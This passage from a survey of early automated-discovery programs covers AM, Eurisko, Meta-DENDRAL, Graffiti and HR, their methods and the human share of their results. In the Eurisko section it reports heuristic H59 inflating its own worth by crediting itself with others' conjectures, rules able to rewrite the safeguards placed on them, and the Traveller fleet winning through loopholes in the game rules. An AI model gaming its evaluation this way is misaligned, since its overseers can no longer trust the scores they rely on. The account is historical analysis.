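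These figures make some of the headline claims look too strong. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, a conference paper by Lenat that rounds the starting concepts down to 100, states that AM rediscovered "hundreds of common concepts" in an hour. He can only have reached that total by counting many trivial ones. Lenat is also inconsistent about AM's originality. The thesis says that AM found no mathematics new to humanity purely on its own, while the evaluation chapter says that a couple of its ideas were new. The thesis's claim is safer, especially after the discovery of Ramanujan's paper.

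### Why AM stalled

AM's work got worse as it moved away from the concepts it had started with. It isolated the numbers with no whole-number square root, but it never came close to inventing fractions. It also failed to master remainders, the relation "greater than" and the greatest common divisor, and its progress in number theory stopped.

Lenat's original explanation was that AM could not make new heuristics for its new concepts. When it reached numbers, it had to study them with rules he had written for objects of any kind. A mathematician would by then have picked up rules of thumb about numbers. Heuristics are hard to write before anyone has explored a field because they are what Lenat calls "compiled hindsight". AM also could not easily inspect or rewrite its own rules, because he had put few constraints on the form of their conditions. He planned to turn each heuristic into a concept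 so that heuristics could work on one another, and did so in his next program, Eurisko. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) added two steps to AM's model of research, one for forming new heuristics and one for changing the representation.

Inventing heuristics turned out to be much harder than inventing mathematical concepts, which made Lenat reconsider why AM had worked. *EURISKO* gives a new explanation, which Lenat developed with John Seely Brown. AM formed concepts by making small edits to short Lisp functions, and Lisp is close enough to mathematics that these edits often produced something meaningful. As we saw, deleting one condition from "equal" gives "same size". Deleting the other gives "starts with the same element", which is also a sensible concept. Similarly, using the same number for both inputs turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling.

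Small edits to heuristics mostly gave useless rules. An example in Lenat's 1983 paper on theory formation helps show why. Suppose we have three rules for using lime on spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If we run out of lime and change "lime" to "lye" in each rule, the rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid still work, because lime is only there to neutralize the acid. The rule for sulphuric acid fails, because lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, and lye doesn't. The three rules look alike because the chemistry that distinguishes them isn't written in any of them.

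In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown ask "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. If they are right about Lisp, Lenat gave AM not only 115 concepts and 250 heuristics but also a language in which many interesting mathematical ideas are only a small edit apart. This is similar to the help BACON got when its designers directed it to sines, although Lenat did not realize at first how much he was giving. The dependence on small edits may also help explain why AM stalled. Later concepts build on earlier ones, so their definitions would probably get longer, and a small edit would be less likely to produce something meaningful.

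Haase, who partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko while working on his own discovery program, Cyrano, looked for AM's fault in one operation. He argues that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use the concepts it produces to make further concepts, a requirement he calls closure. Most of AM's heuristics satisfy it. For example, if AM defines the overlap of two concepts, it can then look for the overlap of the new concept and a third.

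CANONIZE, which AM used exactly once, does not satisfy it. It recognized only a few relations, all of which came from simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting its elements. A bag of Ts has no such internal structure left, so CANONIZE could do nothing more with numbers once it had produced them.

This was a serious loss, because mathematicians use the same step many times. They call two numbers equivalent if they leave the same remainder after division by 3, and so get arithmetic with three numbers. They also treat the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) as equivalent because 1 × 4 = 2 × 2, and so get the fraction ½. Cyrano has a version of CANONIZE that produces whole classes, such as the class of all lists with five elements. Haase expected it to reach both ideas, but it had not done so when he wrote.

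The three explanations are compatible and account for different parts of AM's record. The closeness of Lisp to mathematics explains why AM did so well early on. Haase explains why it never made a second jump like the one from lists to numbers, and Lenat's experiments support Haase on how much depended on that jump. When Lenat removed the concept of equality, AM never found numbers, whereas it could reach multiplication and primes by several routes. But Haase's argument doesn't explain why AM wasted so much effort within number theory, where it had plenty of concepts to combine. Lenat's explanation, that AM lacked suitable heuristics, accounts for that better.

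### How far the thesis described the program

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) called AM's performance impressive but its techniques "somewhat obscure". In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they complained more generally that a researcher's written theory may not match the program in detail, while the working program still makes the theory look credible. Lenat's theory was that a few hundred general rules are enough to guide mathematical discovery. If AM's success depended partly on undocumented code, it would be weaker evidence for that theory.

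Lenat agreed with their moral and wished only that they had chosen someone else's program. His answers to their questions were as follows:

| Question | Lenat's answer |
|---|---|
| Where did AM keep the rules that suggest new tasks? | In one long list, which it ran through whenever the priority of its top task fell too low. |
| Were the listed rules separate in the code? | Often not. He had merged some of them, so the program had about 150 rules, some of them very big. |
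| How could a rule depend on what other rules had tried? | AM went through the rules for a task twice and kept a detailed record of its work on the task. |
| Was the control program more complicated than he had reported? | No, but some of the rules were, and he had not described them in enough detail. |
| What were the "hacks" he mentioned? | Knowledge about writing code in his version of Lisp, with nothing specific to mathematics or to AM's behaviour. |

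Lenat conceded the most in his answer about hacks. He had begun AM as a thesis on automatic programming, and he described writing and testing tiny Lisp programs as a fundamental source of its power. Someone reading the 242 rules in English would not have learned this. His description fits the later explanation that AM's success depended as much on its edits to Lisp code as on its heuristics.

According to *Evaluating AM*, Lenat also could not easily record how much each heuristic contributed, because he had combined many of them into large pieces of code. He could say that the heuristics as a whole were necessary, since AM would do nothing without them, but he had not measured which ones were responsible for its results.

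It is also hard to tell how much people steered AM. Lenat says that every discovery he reports came from an unguided run, and that the best possible guidance from a user could make AM two or three times faster. In the printed trace, the user only names things and asks for an explanation. The names make it easier for a reader to see mathematics in the output, though they don't create the concepts. Lenat also describes a case where the user did steer AM, which had stopped exploring numbers that are the sum of two primes in only one way. In a repeat of the session, the user told it to continue, and it found that the odd ones all have the form p + 2, where p is a prime. Lenat acknowledges that the best examples of AM's work needed a person to develop them fully.

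The evidence for the unguided runs comes mostly from Lenat's own account. Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from am*, notes that very little later work built on AM and that its behaviour proved difficult to replicate or extend. Haase wrote an early version of Cyrano almost directly from Lenat's descriptions, so they were detailed enough to build from, but this doesn't show that the new program would repeat AM's discoveries. AM's source files have since turned up in an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, so it may be possible to check the disputed rules against the code. white-flame, in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, warns that one of the collected files is much newer than the others and that running the program may require an older version.

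## Eurisko: heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat began planning Eurisko in 1976 to make new heuristics, which AM could not do. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) argued that a field opened up by heuristics soon needs heuristics of its own and eventually a new representation. He also argued that a program could search for both, as AM had searched for mathematical concepts.

### From two large slots to many small ones

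Eurisko stores each concept as a unit, a record with named slots that resemble the facets of AM's concepts. Heuristics are units too, so one heuristic can examine or change another. At first, nearly everything important about a heuristic was in two slots, IF and THEN, each containing a block of Lisp code often more than a page long. Small edits had worked well on AM's short definitions, but editing a page of code nearly always spoiled the heuristic.

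Lenat and his colleagues solved this gradually by looking for code that many heuristics shared. Many rules ended by printing a message, for example, so they created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands into it. Eventually no general IF or THEN slot was left. A heuristic now consisted of many smaller slots, including these:

- IfPotentiallyRelevant: a quick test of whether the rule might apply
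- IfTrulyRelevant: a slower test of whether it does apply
- ThenConjecture: code that proposes a conjecture
- ThenDefineNewConcepts: code that creates new units

The average amount of code in a slot fell from 60 lines to 3, and the code in each slot had a predictable form and purpose. The ThenDefineNewConcepts slot, for example, always held a series of commands for creating units and filling them in. An edit that kept to the slot's form usually produced a meaningful rule, though not necessarily a good one.

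Each kind of slot also has its own unit. The unit for the slot IsA, which lists the classes something belongs to, records that the slot's entries form a set and that its inverse is Examples. Eurisko can therefore add a new kind of slot by creating another unit. One heuristic proposes this when slots of some kind average three times as many entries as slots in general. During the work on chip design, the slot Parts grew to dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, so Eurisko replaced it with separate slots for gates, doped regions, channel regions and wires.

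### Editing a rule

Eurisko's work on Lisp programming included a simple case of specialization. Lisp has two tests of equality. EQ checks whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL checks whether their contents match, which can take longer. Eurisko began with a unit for each test and no recorded link between them. It collected examples of both and conjectured, correctly, that any two objects that pass EQ also pass EQUAL.

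Eurisko already had a general heuristic for replacing a function g with a function f if f can often do the same job with fewer resources. Setting f to EQ and g to EQUAL produced a new heuristic, "If you can use EQ instead of EQUAL, do it to save time".

Lenat considers this a valid rule for Lisp programmers, but it is hard to tell when the "if you can" condition holds. Two lists may have the same contents without being the same object, so EQ sometimes rejects a pair that EQUAL accepts. When Eurisko made the substitution in its own code, it usually introduced a bug and only occasionally improved the code. It later grouped EQ with another function as fast but dangerous, which Lenat thought was a useful concept for programmers.

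Eurisko could also learn from a bad edit. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic proposed generalizing it. Eurisko changed the AND in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot to OR. The new rule passed the quick test much more often than H12 but the full test no more often, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It followed each of these rules only some of the time and recorded how they performed. It permanently kept two: a rule against replacing AND with OR in any If slot of a heuristic, and a variant of a rule against generalizing IfPotentiallyRelevant.

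### The rule that took the credit

Every unit has a worth between 0 and 1000, which rises when the unit proves useful. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko made, quickly reached nearly the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what was so good about it. When they monitored it, they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a conjecture with high worth appeared.

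This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually protected a small part of the code from changes by the rest of the system. Another rule was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Lenat hoped that Eurisko would improve its control program too. He stored the loop that chooses a topic, a task and a heuristic as units, so that the program could edit it as it edited other units. This helped Eurisko explain what it was doing and detect when a function had run suspiciously long. But its attempts to modify the loop always produced bugs, which Lenat blames on its poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works. He compares a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, where a random change is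 likely to cause an error. Eurisko succeeded in automatic programming only with functions that people had already divided into slots.

### Designing a fleet for Traveller

Eurisko's best-known success came in the science-fiction game Traveller. In its Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, each player had a trillion credits to design a fleet of spaceships. According to Lenat, most battles involved little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. The rules filled more than a hundred pages, and nobody connected with Eurisko had played the game before.

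Lenat typed in 146 units describing the weapons, the types of damage and the rules of combat. The unit for energy guns is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships with moderate armour and one huge weapon each. This fleet was close to what the game's designers had found with a mathematical model, and to what most other players brought.

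Eurisko then made changes to the fleet, at first randomly, and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it listed the differences between winner and loser, proposed several rules that could explain the result, and tested them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others. It found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all helped. It lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100, because a player could buy enough armour to make a ship immune to them.

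By the time Lenat wrote up the project in 1982, these searches had taken about 1,300 hours of computing. Each battle took between 2 and 30 minutes to simulate, so Eurisko can have run at most 39,000 of them. A ship had about 50 parameters with ten values each, which gives some 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Eurisko could try only a tiny fraction of these, so it depended on its rules to choose promising ones.

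One rule it found was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships when about 100 were allowed. collins355, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, gives the full list:

| Class | Number | Tons each | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Armoured missile ship built from a hollowed-out asteroid |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Fuel tender |
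| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carries a large gun for killing ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Carries a large particle weapon for killing small ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | Very agile "lifeboat" |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | Fighter |

Eurisko discovered the lifeboat by accident, when an otherwise awful fleet included a small, agile ship with no armour that the winning side could not hit in round after round. Eurisko made it a rule to include such a ship, then looked for a design that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea.

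In a typical battle, 20 enemy ships destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange and lost five of their own. After two exchanges, the enemy had 11 ships left and Eurisko had 70. After four, the enemy had one and Eurisko had 46. Most later opponents resigned early. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only his fast ship in the line, withdraw and repair the rest, and start again. He could repeat this until he was winning, so his opponent surrendered.

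The organizers then prohibited repairs, among other changes, and Lenat ran Eurisko again for 1982. Many of its specific rules were useless, but most of its general ones still held. It produced a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again. This win is better evidence of learning than the first, because some of what Eurisko had learned still applied after the game changed.

### How much of the victory belonged to Eurisko?

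After every twelve hours or so of computing, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gives himself about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40 percent, and says neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them, while he recognized the importance of the rest and sometimes caught errors that would have wasted a lot of its time. Lenat was therefore part of the evaluator, and we can't tell from the record which heuristics would have survived without him.

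Lenat also says that Eurisko found loopholes in the rules, not insights into naval design. In the game, a hit on the crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so it had no effect. Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped here, because other players used ideas from real warfare.

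Evidence from outside Lenat's papers supports the 1981 victory but makes it look less exceptional. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft that survives in Lenat's files, Housman (1982) reports that "Rocks" had unexpectedly won tournaments in 1981 and that the nuclear missile was the best weapon. This fits a fleet of asteroids armed with missiles. Lenat claims the win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but according to Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), there were three national tournaments that year, with three different winners and no play-off.

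Lenat says that a similar, less extreme fleet came second, so at least one other player had reached much the same idea, apparently without Eurisko. Hobby Pages describes the fleets that won the other two tournaments as conventional, which is hard to reconcile with Housman's plural "tournaments". If Housman is right, several people already knew that asteroid fleets were a good strategy.

Some of Lenat's details also differ from the fleet list. He describes one small ship as purely defensive, but the list has seven Wasps, with missiles and the same armour code as the main warships. He says the ships meant to kill lifeboats had no armour, but the Quellers have some. These may be slips in a short summary of a complicated fleet. The 1982 fleet is harder to check because neither Hobby Pages nor petedavies, a player who asked about the tournaments on a Traveller forum, had a list of its ships.

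Lenat was looking forward to the 1983 tournament when he wrote his paper, but he did not compete again. A participant in the forum discussion *eurisko trillion credit squadron tournaments* says that whether the organizers banned him is still open to interpretation.

None of this shows that Eurisko's ability to change its own heuristics was necessary. A program with a fixed search method might have found an equally good fleet, and *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* proposes testing that. Lenat thought random sampling was unlikely to work in such a large space. His closest evidence comes from a different task, a simulation of biological evolution. The animals hardly improved when mutation was random, but they improved quickly once Eurisko had learned which changes go together. One animal acquired thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears in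 a single generation. But Lenat gives no figures for the comparison, and a fixed search method need not be random.

### Mathematics and chip design

For mathematics, Lenat gave Eurisko the set theory that AM had started with and fifty heuristics, which covered most of what AM's much longer list had done. Eurisko repeated many of AM's results. With about 200 mathematical concepts in place, it ran for some 500 hours and considered another thousand. It rated 200 of these as interesting, and people who inspected them later agreed. Those 200 included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot.

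One of the heuristics came from Eurisko's work with multiplication, which is quick, and its inverse, finding all the factorizations of a number, which is slow. The heuristic is to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. This is sensible advice, but it applies to any kind of computing. Lenat regrets that Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. He suggests that mathematicians had left little for shallow methods to find in such well-explored fields, and that the rigid, traditional way he had organized the mathematics may also be to blame.

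Chip design was a younger field. Lenat worked with James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, on circuits with several layers of components. Eurisko generated a device, worked out how its output depended on its inputs, and checked whether this matched a function it could already use. At first it combined materials and electric fields, and quickly produced well-known devices such as the silicon diode. Lenat explains that these were "short sentences" in the language he and his colleagues had defined.

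Gibbons thought this level too detailed, so they switched to paths along which current can flow. Heuristics about symmetry then led Eurisko to a device with two metal inputs, two n-doped regions and two p-doped regions around a central channel. Electrons flow between the n-doped regions if either input is high, and positive charge flows between the p-doped regions if either input is low.

| Input A | Input B | Path between n-doped regions | Path between p-doped regions |
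|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Closed | Open |
| Low | High | Open | Open |
| High | Low | Open | Open |
| High | High | Open | Closed |

If "open" means that current can flow, the first path computes OR and the second computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are high. When the inputs differ, both currents cross the same central region at right angles. In a stack, neighbouring devices share parts, so each device needs only one region of each type.

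This device is the strongest candidate for a useful discovery by Eurisko. Lenat calls it powerful and says that it became the basic component of his group's multilayer designs. His 1983 paper reports no measurements from a finished chip. It also doesn't mention a patent, though admirers of Eurisko sometimes say the device was the subject of one, so that claim can't be relied on without a patent number. People had chosen a level of description that made the device easy to find, and Gibbons was to work out how to build whatever looked interesting.

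Eurisko did best in fleet design and chip design. Lenat concludes that discovery programs work best in large, little-explored fields where they can simulate experiments. He concedes that he derived these criteria from Eurisko's record, so using them to explain that record is circular, and he says that only further work could test them.

### Did the new slots change the representation?

Eurisko altered the format in which it stored its concepts, which AM could not do. Boden credits it with transforming its own processing. But the new slots are definitional extensions. "Gates" means the entries under Parts that have the format of a gate, and joining the new lists together recovers the old Parts slot. The distinction between a gate and a wire was new to the program but already familiar to chip designers.

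The split did make a practical difference. Eurisko's editing operations work on one slot at a time, so a program with a Gates slot can change a device's gates and leave its wires alone. A single edit is then more likely to produce a design that makes sense. Lenat and his colleagues had gained the same benefit by dividing up IF and THEN, and Lenat came to think that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics. But he and his colleagues had done the most important part of the work on representation. Eurisko extended a language they had designed, in which each slot was already a unit and which already had rules for splitting slots.

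The simulator also limited what Eurisko could discover. Lenat gives the example of a discovery program that experiments in a simulated Newtonian world and may find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's reformulation of them, but not Einstein's. Similarly, Eurisko's fleets could only exploit a combat system that people had written. Eurisko could change how it described a fleet, but it had no way to assess whether winning such battles was the right test of one.

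### The recovered source code

For four decades, people who wanted to understand Eurisko had to rely mainly on Lenat's papers, which gave few technical details. Lenat kept the source code to himself and later said that he had no copy of AM or Eurisko. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how the code turned up in November 2023. White_Flame searched for the names of AM's four files, which Lenat had given in his thesis, and found them in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, together with Eurisko and material on Traveller. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death.

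In 2024 a programmer called seveno4 got Eurisko running with almost no changes. It runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the Lisp system Lenat had used. Sengul (2024) reports that Medley now works on modern computers and in a web browser. The repository that holds Lenat's program has instructions for compiling and starting it.

Researchers can now compare the published heuristics with the code and count how many slots each one really has. They may also be able to separate Lenat's contributions from the program's, because each unit's MyCreator slot names either the person who typed the unit in or the heuristic that made it. H59 is a reason to treat these records with some caution.

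Repeating the discoveries would be harder. A fair test has to start from the units Eurisko had before a discovery, but the surviving files may include later additions. For the Traveller fleets, someone would also have to make the decisions Lenat made each morning, because the program does not contain them. Nobody appears to have published a successful repeat of the fleet designs, the mathematics or the chip device.

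## Meta-DENDRAL, Graffiti and HR: results that specialists could use

BACON and AM mostly rediscovered known results, but specialists found more use for the results of three other programs. Meta-DENDRAL found rules that its designers published in a chemistry journal in 1976. Graffiti proposed conjectures that well-known mathematicians tried to prove or refute. HR, a successor to AM in spirit, defined sequences of whole numbers that were accepted into the main reference work on such sequences.

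### Meta-DENDRAL: how molecules break

A mass spectrometer bombards a compound with electrons, which break its molecules into fragments. It then sorts the charged fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum shows which masses occur and how often, and chemists use it to work out the structure of the original molecule.

Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, wanted to automate this reasoning because NASA hoped to put a mass spectrometer on Mars, where it might detect compounds missing from every library on Earth. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe the resulting program in *DENDRAL*. DENDRAL generates the possible structures for a given set of atoms and rejects those that don't fit the data. It needs rules about where molecules break, and Meta-DENDRAL was built to find these rules from the spectra of molecules with known structures.

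Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, in *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, explain an early version. It first looks for possible explanations of each spectrum, using three primitive operations: breaking a bond, moving a hydrogen atom or a charge, and placing the charge on a particular atom. One of their examples is this molecule:

CH₃–CO–CH₂–CH₂–CH₃

Its spectrum has a peak at mass 58. Breaking the bond between the two CH₂ groups leaves CH₃–CO–CH₂ on the left, with a mass of 57 (three carbons at 12, five hydrogens at 1 and one oxygen at 16). The program therefore proposed that a hydrogen atom also moved over from the right-hand side. Chemists had already reached the same conclusion, and experiments had confirmed that the hydrogen comes from the CH₃ at the far end. The mass is the same whichever hydrogen moves, so the generator also proposed a hydrogen from the neighbouring CH₂.

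The number of possible explanations grows very quickly. There are 2ᵇ − 1 ways to break one or more of b bonds, which is more than a million for a molecule with 20 bonds, even before any hydrogen moves. The program reduced this number in three ways:

- It considered each set of broken bonds only once, whatever the order of the breaks.
- It abandoned a line of explanation when the spectrum had no peak at the mass of the fragment.
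- It allowed only one atom or charge to move after each break.

The last two are heuristics and can discard a correct explanation. For example, chemists knew of processes in which two or three hydrogens move, but this version could not find them.

Next, the program looked for processes that could explain several spectra at once. The published version started from the general rule that any bond breaks and added details about the surrounding atoms when these improved the fit. It then merged overlapping rules and removed those that predicted too many peaks missing from the spectra. The rules published in 1976 included some for ketoandrostanes, a family of steroids. Each rule specified which bonds break and which fragment keeps the charge. The 1976 rules are arguably the first results from a discovery program that a scientific journal published as new science.

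Chemists had given the program a lot of help. It relied on a "half-order theory", a set of limits on what could plausibly happen inside the mass spectrometer. As Lindsay and colleagues describe it, a double bond never breaks, two bonds from the same carbon atom never break together (except bonds to hydrogen), and at most two hydrogens move between fragments. The designers chose mass spectrometry partly because DENDRAL already contained a good theory of it, so they knew what a correct answer looked like. But the field was young and growing quickly, which left room for new rules. This fits Lenat's later conclusion that discovery programs do best in little-explored fields.

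Buchanan and colleagues wrote that Meta-DENDRAL "does not invent new primitives", and that a more advanced program ought to discover for itself how to represent molecules and which basic processes to consider. Meta-DENDRAL treated a molecule as a set of atoms with bonds between them, so it could not have found a rule that depends on, say, how strongly an atom attracts electrons. Its rules for ketoandrostanes were new, but they used existing terms.

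Publication did not lead to wide use. Lindsay and colleagues admit that the DENDRAL programs had little effect on organic chemistry and that probably few chemists had heard of them. They suggest that the most useful part, a structure generator called CONGEN, helped most when it produced between a dozen and a hundred candidates. With fewer, a chemist could probably have solved the problem unaided, and with a thousand or more, the problem was still unsolved. When they used CONGEN to check about a dozen published papers, it often found other structures that satisfied the stated constraints. The chemist's structure was still the right one in all but one case, where the chemist agreed that a few of the alternatives might be correct.

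### Graffiti: conjectures about graphs

Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s. It makes conjectures about graphs, which consist of points called vertices and lines that link some of them. The conjectures relate invariants, numbers that depend only on which vertices have lines between them. Three invariants are enough to show how it works:

- The average distance is the mean number of steps between two vertices by the shortest route.
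- The radius is the smallest number r such that some vertex is within r steps of all the others.
- The independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no lines between them.

| Graph | Average distance | Radius | Independence number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five vertices, with a line between every two | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Star with a centre and four outer vertices | 1.6 | 1 | 4 |
| Path of four vertices | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |

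Graffiti tests an inequality on every graph in its database and rejects it if any is a counterexample. The path rules out "the radius is at most the average distance", and the star rules out the reverse inequality. But in all three graphs the average distance is at most the independence number. Graffiti made this conjecture, and the mathematician Fan Chung proved it for all connected graphs in 1988.

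Finding inequalities that hold for a few dozen graphs is easy. Finding interesting ones is much harder. Fajtlowicz let the program choose from 20 invariants and the number 1, which gives almost 36,000 candidates of the form I + J ≤ K + L with four different terms. More than half of Graffiti's code was there to remove trivial or uninteresting conjectures. DeLaVina, in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*, describes several of its filters from the program code and her work with Fajtlowicz:

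- One removes conjectures that follow from two others. If A ≤ B and B ≤ C, there is no need to report A ≤ C.
- Another removes sums with an obvious explanation. Since the radius is never larger than the diameter (the greatest distance between two vertices), it is no surprise that the radius is at most the diameter plus something else.
- A third removes a conjecture about a special class of graphs if it also holds for a wider class.
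- A fourth favours conjectures that relate different kinds of invariant. It stores the invariants in family trees and measures how far apart they are.

In the 1990s Fajtlowicz and DeLaVina added the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps a new bound only if it is stronger than all the existing bounds for at least one graph in the database. For example, the average distance and the radius are both lower bounds on the independence number. The average distance is stronger for the star and the radius for the path, so the program would keep both.

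By 2004 Graffiti's conjectures had inspired about eighty papers and parts of five doctoral theses, according to DeLaVina. Noga Alon, Paul Erdős and László Lovász were among the mathematicians who wrote about them. This is much stronger evidence of interest from specialists than Lenat had for AM, though it doesn't show what share of the conjectures were good. The public list, *Written on the Wall*, has 746 entries from the 1980s version alone, and one paper may deal with several conjectures or only part of one.

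Many of Graffiti's conjectures needed more thorough testing than the program could do. Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs in a session with the 1980s version. *A Computational Attack on the Conjectures of Graffiti* tested over 200 of the conjectures on every graph with ten or fewer vertices, about 12 million graphs, and reports both new counterexamples and proofs. A refuted conjecture could still be useful, because Fajtlowicz added counterexamples to the database and ran the program again.

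He usually did this several times before announcing anything, and then announced only some of the results. He explained that he could not estimate the value of the others and did not want to send people too many conjectures that were true but trivial. The eighty papers therefore respond to conjectures that an expert had selected from Graffiti's output. This selection makes the program's success rate look higher than it was, though it doesn't explain where the good conjectures came from.

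Work on Graffiti's descendants continues. DeLaVina wrote Graffiti.pc, and Larson and Van Cleemput have used a new version of the Dalmatian heuristic to make conjectures about matrices and whole numbers as well as graphs. *Automated conjecturing in mathematics with TxGraffiti* (2024) and *In Reverie Together* (2025) describe TxGraffiti, a successor that dates from 2016. It uses optimization methods to search tables of invariants and leaves the proofs to others. Its developers say that it has contributed to peer-reviewed theorems and dozens of research projects. But like Graffiti, it looks for relations between quantities already in its tables, so a conjecture can be new without containing a new concept.

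### HR: refactorable numbers

HR forms new concepts. Simon Colton developed it with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh in the late 1990s and named it after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. HR stores each concept as a table of examples, and its production rules build a new table from one or two existing ones. For example, one rule counts the entries for each object, and another finds the entries that two tables share.

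When Colton first tried HR on number theory, he gave it three tables of facts about the whole numbers up to 100. HR produced one of its concepts from a table of divisors in only two steps. It counted the divisors of each number, then checked whether that count was itself one of the number's divisors.

| Number | Divisors | Count | Is the count a divisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | Yes |
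| 9 | 1, 3, 9 | 3 | Yes |
| 10 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 | No |
| 12 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 6 | Yes |

Colton called a number refactorable if it is divisible by the number of its divisors. The concept is a definitional extension, since one can always write out the definition instead of the term. But it has some interesting properties, such as that all odd refactorable numbers are squares. An odd number has only odd divisors, so if the count of its divisors is one of them, that count must be odd. Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 5 for 15, except that the square root of a square number pairs with itself, so only squares have an odd number of divisors.

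Colton proved this and most of the other early results himself, and he said that HR had done only the easy part by inventing the concept. He also conjectured that no three consecutive whole numbers are all refactorable, and Zelinsky proved it in 2002, according to MathWorld's *Refactorable Number*.

HR also made conjectures, with mixed success. One was, in effect, that no square refactorable number is divisible by one less than its number of divisors. Colton believed this until he found the counterexample 36,360,900, which has 135 divisors and is divisible by both 135 and 134. HR could not have found it because its tables stopped at 100.

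A better conjecture came from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of whole-number sequences. Colton asked HR to find sequences in it that contain all the refactorable numbers. One of HR's answers was the sequence of numbers that leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 8. Colton had not known that all refactorable numbers leave one of these remainders, and he proved it. HR deserves more credit for finding this relation than for its definition, although Colton had chosen what it should look for.

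### A machine invention from 1990

Colton had good reason to think that refactorable numbers were new. He had noticed the sequence in HR's output before he knew its definition, and he couldn't find it in the Encyclopedia or in a preliminary search of the literature. In February 1999 he published the numbers as a machine invention.

On 23 March, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper told him that they had defined the same numbers in a 1990 paper, under the name "tau numbers". They had also proved that the numbers have a natural density of zero, meaning their share of the whole numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows. Colton added a correction and called the numbers a machine reinvention.

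The mistake is similar to Lenat's with maximally divisible numbers, but Colton had checked much more carefully. He could learn from the Encyclopedia only that nobody had submitted the sequence, and a search for "refactorable" would not have led him to "tau numbers". Colton later enabled HR to compare its sequences with a copy of the Encyclopedia. This works well for discarding familiar sequences, but it would not have prevented the original mistake, because the tau numbers were missing from the database.

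HR reached the definition independently of the 1990 paper, since it had only its tables and production rules to work from. Colton pointed out that the paper also supports his claim that HR could produce interesting concepts, because two mathematicians had recently thought the same numbers worth writing about.

Colton was more cautious about his next example, a function that counts the ways to write n as a × b where a divides b. For 36 there are four: 1 × 36, 2 × 18, 3 × 12 and 6 × 6. HR then defined the numbers that have more of these products than any smaller number. Colton proved that they are exactly the squares of Ramanujan's highly composite numbers, which AM had reinvented. He claimed only that HR might have been the first to define them in this way.

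### How much did people contribute?

People framed the problem for all three programs but left them different amounts of work. Meta-DENDRAL had the narrowest task, with a detailed theory for identifying plausible explanations. Graffiti's users chose the graphs and invariants, while HR could define new quantities from a few tables. Users had to discard more of the output when a program had more freedom. Most of the unfamiliar sequences that HR produced did not seem very interesting, and Colton first submitted seven to the Encyclopedia, which later accepted a total of seventeen.

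Who selected a result matters less once specialists can test it themselves. A proof of a Graffiti conjecture is just as good even if Fajtlowicz discarded a hundred others first, and chemists can check whether a Meta-DENDRAL rule about steroids predicts new spectra. Whether a concept is interesting is harder to test, so HR's concepts depended more on Colton's judgement, at least until someone proved something surprising about them.

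The programs themselves contributed mainly by searching thoroughly among simple possibilities that people had overlooked. Mathematicians had counted divisors for centuries, yet Kennedy and Cooper's definition dates only from 1990, perhaps because it looks too simple to be worth studying, which would not stop a program from generating it. Specialists could use the results immediately because the designers had given the programs the specialists' own vocabulary.

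## Adam and later robot scientists: new facts from automated experiments

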